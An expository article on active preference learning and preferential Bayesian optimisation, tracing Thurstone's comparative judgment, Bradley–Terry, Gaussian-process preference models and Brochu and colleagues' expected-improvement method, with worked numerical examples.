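# Active preference learning from discrete choices and preferential Bayesian optimisation

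## Comparisons, latent utility and Bayesian optimisation

Active preference learning is a family of statistical methods for working out what a user wants from their choices while asking few questions. The user sees two options and says which is better. A model uses the answers to estimate a hidden function that gives each option its value to the user, and the estimate helps to pick the next question. When the aim is to find the best option rather than map the whole function, this is usually called preferential Bayesian optimisation. The methods combine a model of judgment from 1920s psychology with tools from economics and machine learning.

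*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a typical user, a graphics artist who can recognise the right look for a surface but cannot write it down as a formula. The rendering program offers sliders for quantities the artist never studied, such as "specularity" and "Fresnel reflectance coefficient". One adjustment makes the surface too shiny, the next makes it dull enough but too dark, and fixing the darkness makes the shine wrong again. After each adjustment, the artist has to wait for a new image.

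Brochu and colleagues treat this fiddling as optimisation, in which the artist looks for the maximum of a function that exists only in the artist's judgment. They call this function the valuation. Most later papers call it the latent utility function, f, where f(x) is the value to the user of the slider settings x.

### Why ask for choices

An alternative is to ask the artist to score each image out of ten. Brochu and colleagues object that a person's scale drifts, so a 7 early in a session means something different from a 7 late in it, and that scoring takes more mental effort than choosing. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, raise problems that would remain even without drift. Two people may mean different things by a 3, it is hard to say how bad an image has to be to deserve a 1, and a rater may want to give something a 15.

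These arguments are sensible, but their proponents offer little evidence for them. Brochu and colleagues cite earlier literature for the claim that choices give more robust results, but don't test it. Tsukida and Gupta reason from examples. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, call choosing "a more robust measurement of preference" than rating or full ranking, and cite a book from 2000. None of them compares the results of both procedures on the same users.

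However, the answer to one comparison holds at most one bit of information, while a score out of ten can hold up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so a fairly noisy rating might still be more informative than a noiseless choice. Choices also have their own biases. Tsukida and Gupta mention that the order of the options can sway the answer, but they set the problem aside. The case for comparisons seems strongest for users like the artist, who have no scale in mind to begin with.

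### The random utility model

The standard model of choice starts from the fact that the same person, shown the same pair on different occasions, can give different answers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone observed this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) and concluded that the impression an object makes varies. A handwriting specimen, for example, seems a little better on one day than on another, and its impressions scatter around a most common value. When comparing two specimens, the observer picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment.

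Thurstone called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing of objects that makes a single observer's impressions of each object normally distributed, without claiming to know how impressions scatter in the mind. The definition can still be tested, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one object normal ought to do the same for its neighbours. In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone stressed that the method needs no physical measurement of the objects and no notion of a correct answer. It therefore suits both children's drawings and the artist's surfaces.

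In modern notation, the user's momentary utilities for options x and y are

u(x) = f(x) + eₓ and u(y) = f(y) + e_y,

where the two errors are independent and normal with mean zero and variance σ². The user chooses x when u(x) > u(y), which is the same as e_y − eₓ < f(x) − f(y). The difference of two independent normal errors is itself normal, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². Dividing both sides by the standard deviation √2σ leaves a standard normal variable on the left, so

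P(x chosen over y) = Φ((f(x) − f(y)) / (√2σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This is the probit likelihood. Suppose √2σ = 1. A utility gap of 0.5 then gives a choice probability of Φ(0.5) = 0.69, so the user picks the better option about seven times in ten. A gap of zero gives a coin flip, and a gap of 2 gives 0.98.

Thurstone inverted the formula to recover the distance between two objects from the proportion of times an observer prefers one to the other. The general law allows each object its own variance and allows the two errors to be correlated. The version above, which Thurstone called Case V, assumes equal variances and zero correlations. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling", but it has proved more useful than that, partly because Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that the correlations need not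 be zero as long as they are all equal. A common correlation r changes the variance of the difference from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − r), which is still the same for every pair.

The main rival replaces Φ with a logistic curve. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength π and sets

P(i chosen over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that i is chosen over j as π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)). If f is the logarithm of π, this becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(i) − f(j)))), which depends only on the difference in utility. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952.

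The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from an assumption about noise or from an axiom about choice. The first derivation replaces the normal errors with errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random values. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic curve, which gives the formula. The second derivation uses an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. If p_T(i) is the chance that the user picks i from the full set of options T, then for any smaller set S containing i, the axiom requires the chance of picking i to be p_T(i) divided by the sum of p_T(k) over every k in S. Removing options therefore leaves the relative odds of the remaining ones unchanged. When S contains only i and j, and each option's strength is proportional to its p_T, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

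The choice between the two curves matters little in practice. The table gives the probability of picking the better option under each curve, with utility scaled so that the error in the utility difference has variance 1 in both cases.

| Utility gap | Probit | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.712 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

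The probit and Bradley–Terry models differ mainly in the tails. At a gap of 3, the probability of a wrong answer is about 1 in 740 under the probit model and about 1 in 230 under the Bradley–Terry model. A careless click on an obviously worse option therefore distorts the fit of a probit model more.

Economists took up the same idea for a different purpose. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) presents probit and logit as two cases of one rule, which applies a cumulative distribution function to a difference in utility. In McFadden's models, utility is a weighted sum of attributes such as cost and travel time, so it can also be calculated for options that nobody has yet seen. McFadden tested this on the BART railway in San Francisco before it opened. In a later article in Access Magazine, McFadden recalled forecasting that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast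 was about 15%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden added that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and their use of buses.

McFadden's choice probabilities arise because tastes differ across a population, whereas the artist's arise because one person wavers. The same formula applies in both cases, but a model of one user's choices should not average over other people's tastes. Both interpretations also assume that a single f underlies the answers, which fails if a user's preferences form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

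### What choices cannot reveal

The probit choice probability depends on f and σ only through the ratio (f(x) − f(y)) / (√2σ). Adding a constant to every value of f, or doubling both f and σ, leaves this ratio and therefore every choice probability unchanged. So no number of choices can determine the zero or the unit of utility.

Tsukida and Gupta compare the result to a temperature scale, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions and 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. Thurstone took one specimen as the zero and its scatter as the unit, while Tsukida and Gupta set √2σ = 1, as the example above does. Comparisons can therefore show that one surface is better than another, but not that either is good. Nor can they show that one user cares more than another, because each user's utility is measured in units of that user's own noise.

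If a user always picks the option with the higher utility, their choices reveal only the order of the options. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, point out that any increasing transformation of the utility function f then predicts exactly the same choices. Information about distances in utility therefore comes from the user's mistakes. For example, two options that split the choices 69 to 31 are closer in utility than two that split them 98 to 2. The estimated distance also depends on the assumed noise distribution, since logistic and normal noise convert the same split into slightly different distances.

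### Gaussian processes

Thurstone's method needs many judgments of each pair, but the artist will give only one. The observed proportion is therefore 0 or 1, and inverting the formula gives an infinite distance. Pooling the answers from all pairs does not always solve this. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite Bradley–Terry strengths: however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first. The answers of a user who never makes a mistake violate this condition, because nothing beats the favourite.

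The way out is to assume something about f before the first question. A Gaussian process, or GP, is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Two ingredients define it. The mean function is usually zero everywhere, which costs nothing here because the zero of utility is arbitrary. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and it does most of the work. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

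k(x, x′) = σₖ² exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / (2ℓᵢ²)),

where i runs over the sliders, σₖ² sets how widely f varies and each lengthscale ℓᵢ sets how far slider i must move before the utility changes much.

For one slider running from 0 to 1, with σₖ² = 1 and ℓ = 0.2, settings 0.1 apart have a correlation of exp(−0.125) = 0.88, so anything learned about one applies almost fully to the other. Settings 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.04 and are nearly independent. The kernel encodes the assumption that similar settings look similar to the user. Unlike McFadden's weighted sums, it does not require f to be a straight line or any other fixed shape.

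Now suppose for a moment that the user could report utilities as numbers, with normal measurement errors of variance τ². After measurements y at a set of points, the posterior, meaning what the model believes about f once the data are in, is again a Gaussian process. At any new point x* its mean and variance are

μ(x*) = k*ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k*,

where K holds the kernel values between the measured points, I is the identity matrix and k* holds the kernel values between x* and the measured points. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near the data.

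A single measurement changes the model's predictions mainly near the measured position. Suppose τ² = 0.1 and the user reports a utility of 2 at slider position 0.3. At position 0.4, the posterior mean rises from 0 to 1.60 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.54. At position 0.8, the mean rises only to 0.08 and the standard deviation stays almost exactly 1.

The computation needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is an obstacle for large data sets. Brochu and colleagues note that this hardly matters when the goal is to ask few questions.

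### The ordinary optimisation loop

Bayesian optimisation uses this posterior to search for the maximum of a function when each measurement is expensive. With numerical measurements the loop has four steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to the measurements so far.
2. Score the candidate points with an acquisition function, a formula that turns the posterior mean and variance at a point into an estimate of how useful a measurement there would be.
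3. Measure the function at the highest-scoring point.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to the first step.

When the budget runs out, the procedure recommends the point it estimates to be best. Simple regret is the difference in utility between the true best option and this recommendation, and it is the usual measure for comparing methods.

The acquisition function has to balance exploitation, which means measuring where the predicted mean is high, against exploration, which means measuring where the variance is high. A search that only exploits can get stuck near the first decent point it finds, while one that only explores tries the user's patience with queries in regions that are probably bad.

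A simple acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. In the one-slider example, with a multiple of 2, position 0.3 scores 2.42, position 0.4 scores 2.68 and position 0.8 scores 2.08. The loop would therefore select 0.4 rather than repeat the measurement at 0.3, the known good position. With a multiple of 4, the unexplored position 0.8 scores highest of the three. Brochu and colleagues use another rule, expected improvement, which scores a point by how much it should beat the best one so far, on average.

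### When the measurement is a choice

Several parts of this loop must change when a person answers "which of these do you prefer?" instead of reporting a number.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the Gaussian process prior multiplied by one factor of Φ for each answer. This product is not a normal distribution. It is skewed, because each answer makes the functions that disagree with it less probable. The formulas for μ and s² therefore no longer apply. The early methods used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred at its peak, and then proceeded as before.

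Each query also now consists of two points, so a search over six sliders becomes a search over twelve numbers unless the method fixes one of the points in advance. A natural choice for the fixed point is the incumbent, the option with the highest estimated utility among those already shown. But that utility is estimated rather than measured, so later answers can change which option is the incumbent.

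Each answer also provides much less information. With the same one-slider prior and √2σ = 1, if the user prefers position 0.3 to position 0.8, the expected utility gap between them moves from 0 to about 0.9. The shift would be the same whether the true gap were tiny or enormous, because the user reports only which setting they prefer. Under the model, the probability that 0.3 really is the better setting is now 80%. If the user had instead preferred 0.3 to 0.4, it would be only 64%, because the prior makes neighbouring settings likely to have similar utilities, so noise could easily have decided the answer.

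Benavoli and Azzimonti show how such answers combine in a simulation of a person choosing a home temperature from 16 options, 10 to 25 °C. The simulated user makes no errors. After 19 comparisons, none of which involved 18 °C, the model could not determine whether the user preferred 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40 comparisons, out of 120 possible pairs, it gave a probability close to 1 that the user preferred 20 °C, although the user had still never compared the two directly.

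## The Gaussian-process preference model of Chu and Ghahramani, 2005

Benavoli and Azzimonti's framework for such problems builds on *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005). Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani, then at University College London, kept Thurstone's account of how a choice arises but put a Gaussian process prior on the utilities. An item can be anything a list of numbers can describe, such as the artist's slider settings, and the model can predict choices between items the user has never seen.

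Chu and Ghahramani estimated the utilities and the uncertainty about them, whereas most machine-learning methods of the time turned each comparison into a training example for a yes-or-no classifier. Later methods for choosing the next question depend on these uncertainty estimates.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose the user has answered m comparisons among n distinct items x₁, …, xₙ, and in comparison k preferred item vₖ to item uₖ. The model gives the n utilities a joint normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix K. The entries of K come from the squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and a single parameter κ = 1/ℓ² for all features. A large κ lets utility change quickly between similar items.

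Chu and Ghahramani use the probit likelihood. The posterior is therefore proportional to the prior multiplied by Φ(z₁)Φ(z₂)⋯Φ(zₘ), with

zₖ = (f(vₖ) − f(uₖ)) / (√2σ).

The scale of utility is arbitrary, so Chu and Ghahramani fix the prior variance of f and estimate σ. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, instead set √2σ = 1, which loses no generality as long as the kernel's variance can be adjusted.

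### Why the posterior has one peak

Finding the most probable utilities means minimising the negative logarithm of the posterior, which is, up to a constant,

S(f) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

The term ½ fᵀK⁻¹f is a bowl centred on zero. Each −ln Φ(zₖ) is a penalty that is steep when the utilities contradict answer k and flattens out when they agree with it. The penalty's second derivative with respect to zₖ is r(zₖ)² + zₖ·r(zₖ), where r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z) and φ is the standard normal density. This is positive for every zₖ, so the penalty curves upwards everywhere. A sum of functions that curve upwards also curves upwards, and Chu and Ghahramani conclude that the minimisation is a convex problem, so any local minimum is the global one. Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a quadratic and jumps to its lowest point, can find this minimum.

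The smallest possible case has two items with independent N(0, 1) utilities, √2σ = 1, and one answer, in which the user chose item 1. The function to minimise is

S = −ln Φ(f₁ − f₂) + ½(f₁² + f₂²).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives f₁ = r(f₁ − f₂) and f₂ = −r(f₁ − f₂), so the gap d = f₁ − f₂ satisfies d = 2r(d). The solution is d = 0.765, which puts the peak at about +0.38 for item 1 and −0.38 for item 2. Starting from zero, Newton's method reaches ±0.35 in one step and ±0.38 in two.

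The calculation also works when answers contradict each other. If a user prefers item 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the three utilities have independent standard normal priors, the posterior peaks at zero for all three items, so the fitted model gives each item an even chance against each of the others. Repeating the same cycle a hundred times would not change this, because a single utility function can produce a cycle only through noise.

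### The Laplace approximation and predictions

The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from the curvature of S at the peak. Its normal distribution has covariance matrix (K⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, where Λ holds the second derivatives of the penalties. When the curvature is sharp, even a small move away from the peak makes the answers much less probable, so the variance is small.

In the two-item example, the answer cuts the variance of the gap f₁ − f₂ from 2 to 1.06. The variance of the sum f₁ + f₂ stays at 2, because a comparison gives no information about whether both items are good or both are bad. Each utility's variance falls only from 1 to 0.77.

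To predict a choice between items r and s, Chu and Ghahramani compute the posterior means μᵣ and μₛ and use

P(r chosen over s) = Φ((μᵣ − μₛ) / √(2σ² + V)),

where V is the posterior variance of f(r) − f(s). For the same two items again, this gives Φ(0.765 / √(1 + 1.06)) = Φ(0.53), or about 0.70. Treating the peak as the truth would give Φ(0.765) = 0.78, which is overconfident after one answer. The exact probability under the model is 0.73, so the approximation errs slightly towards caution here.

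For an item x* that the user has not seen, the posterior mean utility is k*ᵀK⁻¹f̂, where f̂ is the peak of the posterior and k* holds the kernel values between x* and the n items. Suppose x* has a correlation of 0.88 with item 1, as two slider settings 0.1 apart do when ℓ = 0.2, and none with item 2. Its mean utility is then 0.88 × 0.38 = 0.34, and the model gives it a 69% chance of beating item 2.

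The kernel also connects comparisons that share no items. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) fits the model to five answers about points on a line: 0.2 beats 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, 0.35 beats 0.5, and 0.8 beats 0.7. No answer compares 0.7 or 0.8 with any of the other points, so without a prior on f their utilities could shift up or down together without affecting the fit. The Gaussian process prior constrains them because it correlates the utilities of nearby points, such as 0.6 and 0.7.

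Houlsby and colleagues show that the whole model is equivalent to ordinary Gaussian process classification. If g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v), the user prefers u to v with probability Φ(g(u, v)) when √2σ = 1, and g is itself a Gaussian process with kernel

k((u, v), (u′, v′)) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′).

Classification software can therefore fit comparisons once it has this kernel. Houlsby, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues later used a preference kernel to learn from many users together, drawing on similarities in their behaviour. The definition of g also shows that preferences cannot be cyclic, since g(u, v) + g(v, w) must equal g(u, w). *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2020) addresses this restriction.

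### Choosing the kernel and the noise

The calculations so far took κ and σ as known. Chu and Ghahramani choose them by maximising the evidence, which is the probability that the model gave to the user's actual answers before seeing them. The evidence is an average over all possible utilities, and the Laplace approximation turns it into a formula:

P(answers | κ, σ) ≈ exp(−S(f̂)) · |I + KΛ|^(−1/2).

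The factor exp(−S(f̂)) is large when modest utilities explain the answers well. The determinant measures how much the answers narrowed the prior and penalises settings that fit the answers only after narrowing the prior a lot.

For the two-item example, the formula gives 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The true value is exactly 0.5 for any κ and σ, because the model initially has no reason to favour either item, so a single answer contains no information about κ or σ. But the approximation changes with the noise. At √2σ = 0.1 it gives 0.35, so maximising it would favour a larger σ without evidence. This error should matter less when many answers bear on each utility, but a session with an impatient artist may end before there are enough answers.

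Brochu and colleagues first fitted the kernel parameters by maximum likelihood, but decided that this was "unsound due to the scarcity of data" and used rules of thumb instead. They kept the Laplace approximation because it was simple and fast, and because they expected the choice of approximation to matter little compared with the uncertainty in users' judgments. In *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) tried both Laplace and an alternative called expectation propagation on data with ordered grades, but their preference paper uses only Laplace.

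The search for κ and σ may have several local optima, unlike the search for the peak. Chu and Ghahramani climb the gradient of the log evidence, usually from σ = 1 and κ = 1/d, where d is the number of features. They advise trying several starting points and keeping the result with the highest evidence. They also test a version with a separate κ for each feature, called automatic relevance determination (ARD), which can ignore a feature by setting its κ near zero. This version has d + 1 parameters to estimate instead of two.

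### Cost

Each fit requires operations on n × n matrices, which take time proportional to n³. The number of comparisons m has little effect on the time, because each answer only adds a few numbers to the gradient and to Λ. Asking again about items already in the data leaves the matrices the same size.

The experiments compared the Gaussian process with constraint classification using a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. Constraint classification converts each comparison into two training examples, labelled +1 and −1, so its training set grows with the number of comparisons, m. On a set of 201 documents, Chu and Ghahramani found that its computing time rose with about the 2.2 power of m, so ten times as many comparisons took about 160 times as long. The Gaussian process's computing time stayed almost constant as m grew.

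This advantage depends on items appearing in more than one comparison. The 201 documents can form thousands of pairs, but if each item appeared only once, a thousand comparisons would involve 2,000 items, and the Gaussian process would need a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix. The number of items, n, also grows in step with the number of comparisons, m, in an interactive search that introduces a new option with every question, although such a search is short.

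### The experiments

Chu and Ghahramani took five standard data sets normally used to predict a number, such as a house price, and counted the item with the higher number as preferred. For each data set they drew between 100 and 1,000 random pairs for training and 20,000 for testing, and repeated the draw 20 times. The table gives the average percentage of test pairs that each method predicted wrongly.

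| Data set | Features | Training pairs | Support vector machine | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with ARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrimidines | 27 | 100 | 16.01 | 14.43 | 16.56 |
| Triazines | 60 | 300 | 20.37 | 17.78 | 18.26 |
| MachineCpu | 6 | 500 | 15.31 | 12.12 | 12.86 |
| BostonHouse | 13 | 700 | 13.30 | 12.85 | 10.44 |
| Abalone | 10 | 1,000 | 18.76 | 17.29 | 17.35 |

The Gaussian process with a single κ had a lower error rate than the support vector machine on all five data sets. The difference was significant at the 0.01 level on Triazines, MachineCpu and Abalone. On MachineCpu, the Gaussian process made about a fifth fewer errors. The significance tests treat the 20 draws from each data set as independent, although they all come from the same data. The tests therefore show that the result holds for a new draw of pairs from the same data set, but not that it holds for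 new problems.

ARD clearly helped on BostonHouse and nowhere else. On Pyrimidines, where it had to estimate 28 parameters from 100 comparisons, the average error rose by about two points. The spread between draws was also about two points, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the experience of Brochu and colleagues with scarce data.

The 201 documents came from OHSUMED, a collection of medical references for testing search engines. Experts had graded the documents' relevance to one query: 99 were definitely relevant, 59 possibly relevant and 43 irrelevant. Chu and Ghahramani described each document by the weights of 576 words and trained on 100 to 1,000 pairs of documents with different grades. Both methods used a linear kernel, which makes utility a weighted sum of the word weights. They predicted about equally well, and the gain here was in speed.

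The model also extends to preferences between labels, as when a reader would file a story under "sports" rather than "politics". Each label gets its own Gaussian process, and the probit rule compares their values for the same story. In a simulation with 50 training cases and 2 to 10 possible actions to rank, this version outperformed the support vector machine, and its lead grew with the number of actions. It also predicted preferences between labels significantly better on two of five ordinary classification problems, but the two methods were close at picking the single correct label.

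None of these tests involved a person choosing between two options. The regression "preferences" come from numerical targets, so they contain no wavering, cycles or effects of the order in which a user sees the options. For OHSUMED, people graded single documents, which is the kind of scoring that comparisons are supposed to replace. The results are good evidence that the model can recover an ordering when one exists and the features help to predict it, but they provide little evidence of how well the probit rule describes a hesitant user.

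### From random pairs to chosen ones

The training pairs were also random, so the experiments do not show how few questions would suffice if the method could choose them. Chu and Ghahramani mention active learning mainly as a way to train on very large data sets, and leave it to future work. They suggest picking the comparison whose answer should most reduce the entropy of the posterior, a measure of the overall uncertainty about f. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses the same kind of likelihood and cites the 2005 paper for preferential Bayesian optimisation, although the 2005 paper contains no search for a best item.

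Computing this directly is expensive, because it means updating the posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby and colleagues avoid the updates by rewriting the expected reduction as

H[y | data] − E[H[y | f]],

where y is the answer, H is entropy and the average E runs over the current posterior for f. The first term is high when the model cannot predict the answer. Subtracting the second removes the part of that uncertainty that comes from the user's noise, which no amount of learning about f would reduce. A question scores well if the plausible utility functions each predict a confident answer but disagree about which.

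Their approximation ranks the possible next comparisons in the two-item example after item 1 has won. Suppose items 3 and 4 are new and independent of the others, with the same N(0, 1) prior. Comparing item 3 with item 4 should yield 0.41 bits, comparing item 1 with item 3 should yield 0.37, and comparing item 1 with item 2 again should yield 0.26. Comparing item 2 with item 3 should also yield 0.37, because this criterion does not favour comparisons that include the winner.

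Chu and Ghahramani pursued active selection in a second paper in 2005, which Chu presented at a workshop in Whistler, Canada. The recording, *Extensions of Gaussian Processes for Ranking* (Chu, 2007), appeared online later. Brochu and colleagues describe the method as selecting the most informative items from a finite pool to learn the entire latent function. That suits someone who wants to rank the whole pool, but the artist wants one good surface from infinitely many slider settings. Brochu and colleagues therefore thought that learning the exact values of poor settings would take too many questions.

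## Active preference learning with discrete choices: Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007

Brochu and colleagues treat the artist's problem as optimisation rather than regression. Regression aims for a good estimate of the whole function, while optimisation needs accuracy only near the maximum. If the artist dislikes every very shiny surface, it doesn't matter whether the model rates one of them at −2 or −3. Brochu and colleagues illustrate this with two curves fitted to the same function. The regression curve is closer overall but no more accurate at the peak than elsewhere. The optimisation curve is wrong in many places but very close at the peak.

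### The four-step loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Show the user a pair of options and record the choice.
2. Fit the Gaussian process preference model to all the choices so far.
3. From the model's means and variances, work out the expected improvement (EI) of each possible option.
4. Find the option with the highest EI and put it in the next pair.

The other member of the pair is the incumbent. In *Preference Galleries for Material Design*, a poster about the same system, Brochu, Ghosh and de Freitas describe each question as a comparison between the image with the highest predicted value and the image with the highest EI.

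The second step uses the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation, as in Chu and Ghahramani's model. The main difference is that Brochu and colleagues set the kernel's parameters by hand, using rules of thumb based on, for example, how widely they expected the data to spread.

A short session left little alternative. The 2007 method takes its EI formula from *Efficient Global Optimization* by Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), who estimate the kernel from about ten measurements per parameter before the search begins. They use 21 measurements for two parameters and 65 for six, and each measurement is a number rather than a choice. The material gallery starts with only four predetermined comparisons.

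The kernel is set by hand, and the method does not use the user's answers to correct a bad guess. Brochu's doctoral thesis, *Interactive Bayesian optimization* (2010), later replaced the rules of thumb with a method that learns from many users and tasks which settings are plausible.

### Expected improvement

Jones and colleagues show how EI balances exploitation and exploration when minimising a function of one variable. After five measurements, the lowest point of the fitted curve is almost exactly at a local minimum, x = 2.8. Measuring there and refitting only gives a more accurate estimate of that minimum. Uncertainty is greatest at x = 8.3. EI has peaks at both places, but the peak at 2.8 is higher, so they measure there first. EI is then highest at 8.8, on the far side of the range.

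For a user's utility, which the method wants to maximise, let μmax be the estimated utility of the incumbent, and let μ and s be the posterior mean and standard deviation at a candidate point. If the candidate's true utility is f, the improvement is f − μmax when this is positive and zero otherwise. Writing f = μ + sz, where z is a standard normal variable, the improvement is positive when z is greater than −d, with

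d = (μ − μmax) / s.

Averaging the improvement over all such z gives

EI = (μ − μmax)Φ(d) + sφ(d),

where φ is the standard normal density. If s is zero, Brochu and colleagues set EI to zero.

EI increases with both the mean and the standard deviation. Its derivatives with respect to μ and s are Φ(d) and φ(d), respectively. A candidate can therefore have a high EI because its mean is high or because its value is uncertain. But when the mean is far below the incumbent, φ(d) is close to zero, so more uncertainty raises EI very little.

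Suppose the incumbent has μmax = 1 and there are three candidates.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 1 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 16% | 0.008 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 27% | 0.130 |
| C | −1 | 0.9 | 1% | 0.004 |

EI selects B. Candidate A is almost as good as the incumbent, but can't be much better. A rule that always picks the point of maximum variance would select C, the most uncertain of the three, even though C almost certainly loses to the incumbent.

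Harold Kushner's older rule, from 1964, selects the candidate with the highest chance of beating the incumbent. It would also select B here. But a fourth candidate nearly identical to the incumbent, with mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.02, would have a 31% chance of winning. Kushner's rule would select it over B, even though the gain would be imperceptible and the candidate's EI is only 0.004.

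### The signs in the printed formula

The formula in the 2007 paper has μmax − μ where the version above has μ − μmax, both in d and in front of Φ(d). The paper's signs are for minimisation, as in the formula of Jones and colleagues, who were minimising a function. The poster has the same signs. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, which Brochu and de Freitas wrote with Vlad Cora, has the signs for maximisation.

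The difference matters to anyone who copies the formula into a program. If higher utility is better, the printed signs give A a score of 0.11, B 0.63 and C 2.00, so the program would keep showing the artist the surfaces predicted to be worst. The experiments would hardly have come out as they did if the program used in them had done this, so the error is probably only in the write-up.

### Finding the point with the highest EI

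EI is quick to compute at any one point, but its maximum is hard to find because, as Jones and colleagues observe, EI typically has many peaks separated by large areas where it is almost zero. They used a branch-and-bound algorithm, which computes an upper limit on EI over each region and discards regions that cannot contain the maximum. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the maximum, but on a 1990s PC the first step took 139 seconds for one function of two variables, including the time to fit the model. Brochu and colleagues found it very difficult to get useful limits over large regions. They also had little need for a guarantee, since the artist only needs a promising next image.

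They used DIRECT (short for "dividing rectangles") instead. It evaluates EI at the centres of boxes, splits the promising boxes into smaller ones and repeats, without needing derivatives. DIRECT can also stop at any moment and return the best point so far, so the program can keep searching while the user is doing something else, as the *Tutorial* points out. Brochu and colleagues guessed that a gradient-based method might work better for problems with more parameters, but didn't try one.

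### Where the formula fits comparisons badly

The EI formula comes from a setting where the program measures f at the new point, but here the program only observes whether the user prefers that point to the incumbent.

Consider a single slider from 0 to 1, with the kernel used earlier (variance 1, lengthscale 0.2) and √2σ = 1, and a user who has answered one question, preferring position 0.3 to position 0.8. Under the Laplace approximation, the incumbent at 0.3 has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.88. EI reaches its maximum of 0.35 at about position 0.28, and is 0.28 at position 0.5. The program would therefore show the user positions 0.28 and 0.3 to compare. Those two settings have a correlation of 0.995, so the images would look nearly identical and the user's answer would be close to random.

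This mistake arises because the formula treats the incumbent's utility as a known number, μmax, when both utilities are uncertain and positively correlated. Comparing 0.28 with its neighbour is therefore uninformative, even though measuring f directly at 0.28 would be informative.

The assumed noise determines how serious this is. If √2σ is 0.1 instead of 1, the same calculation puts the highest EI at about 0.01 and 0.49, both a reasonable distance from the incumbent. A poor guess at the noise level can therefore keep the search too close to the incumbent from the start. Brochu and colleagues don't discuss the problem, but they report that the first few images in their gallery tend to be points of high variance, which suggests that their settings avoided it. Later researchers found that EI can stall when the data are comparisons.

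### Simulations in two, four and six dimensions

In the first experiments, Brochu and colleagues replaced the user with known functions so that they could measure the error exactly. The simulated user always preferred the point with the higher value. After each answer, they calculated the simple regret of the point with the highest predicted value, a measure that does not penalise the model for errors elsewhere. They ran 50 queries on each function and repeated every experiment 20 times.

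With four and six parameters, the function was the sum over all sliders of

sin(x) + x/3 + sin(12x),

with each x between 0 and 1. The function of two parameters was the same sum minus 1, with negative values replaced by zero. Each slider contributes three peaks, near 0.14, near 0.66 and at the right-hand end, and every combination of them is a peak of the whole function. There are therefore 9 peaks in two dimensions, 81 in four and 729 in six, of which only one is the global maximum.

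In two dimensions, EI had a lower average error after 20 queries than the baseline had after 50. In two and four dimensions, it kept improving until it found the maximum, while the baseline soon levelled off. In six dimensions, neither method came near the maximum, although EI got closer. The errors there are plotted on a scale from 4 to 8, and a setting picked at random would have an average error of about 7.

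Brochu and colleagues blame the size of the space, where the variance was still high almost everywhere after 50 queries. They did not extend the runs because they considered more than 50 questions unacceptable in a real application. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which still compares each new point with an incumbent, allows slightly more on its synthetic benchmarks, with two evaluations plus ten per parameter, or about 61 comparisons for six parameters.

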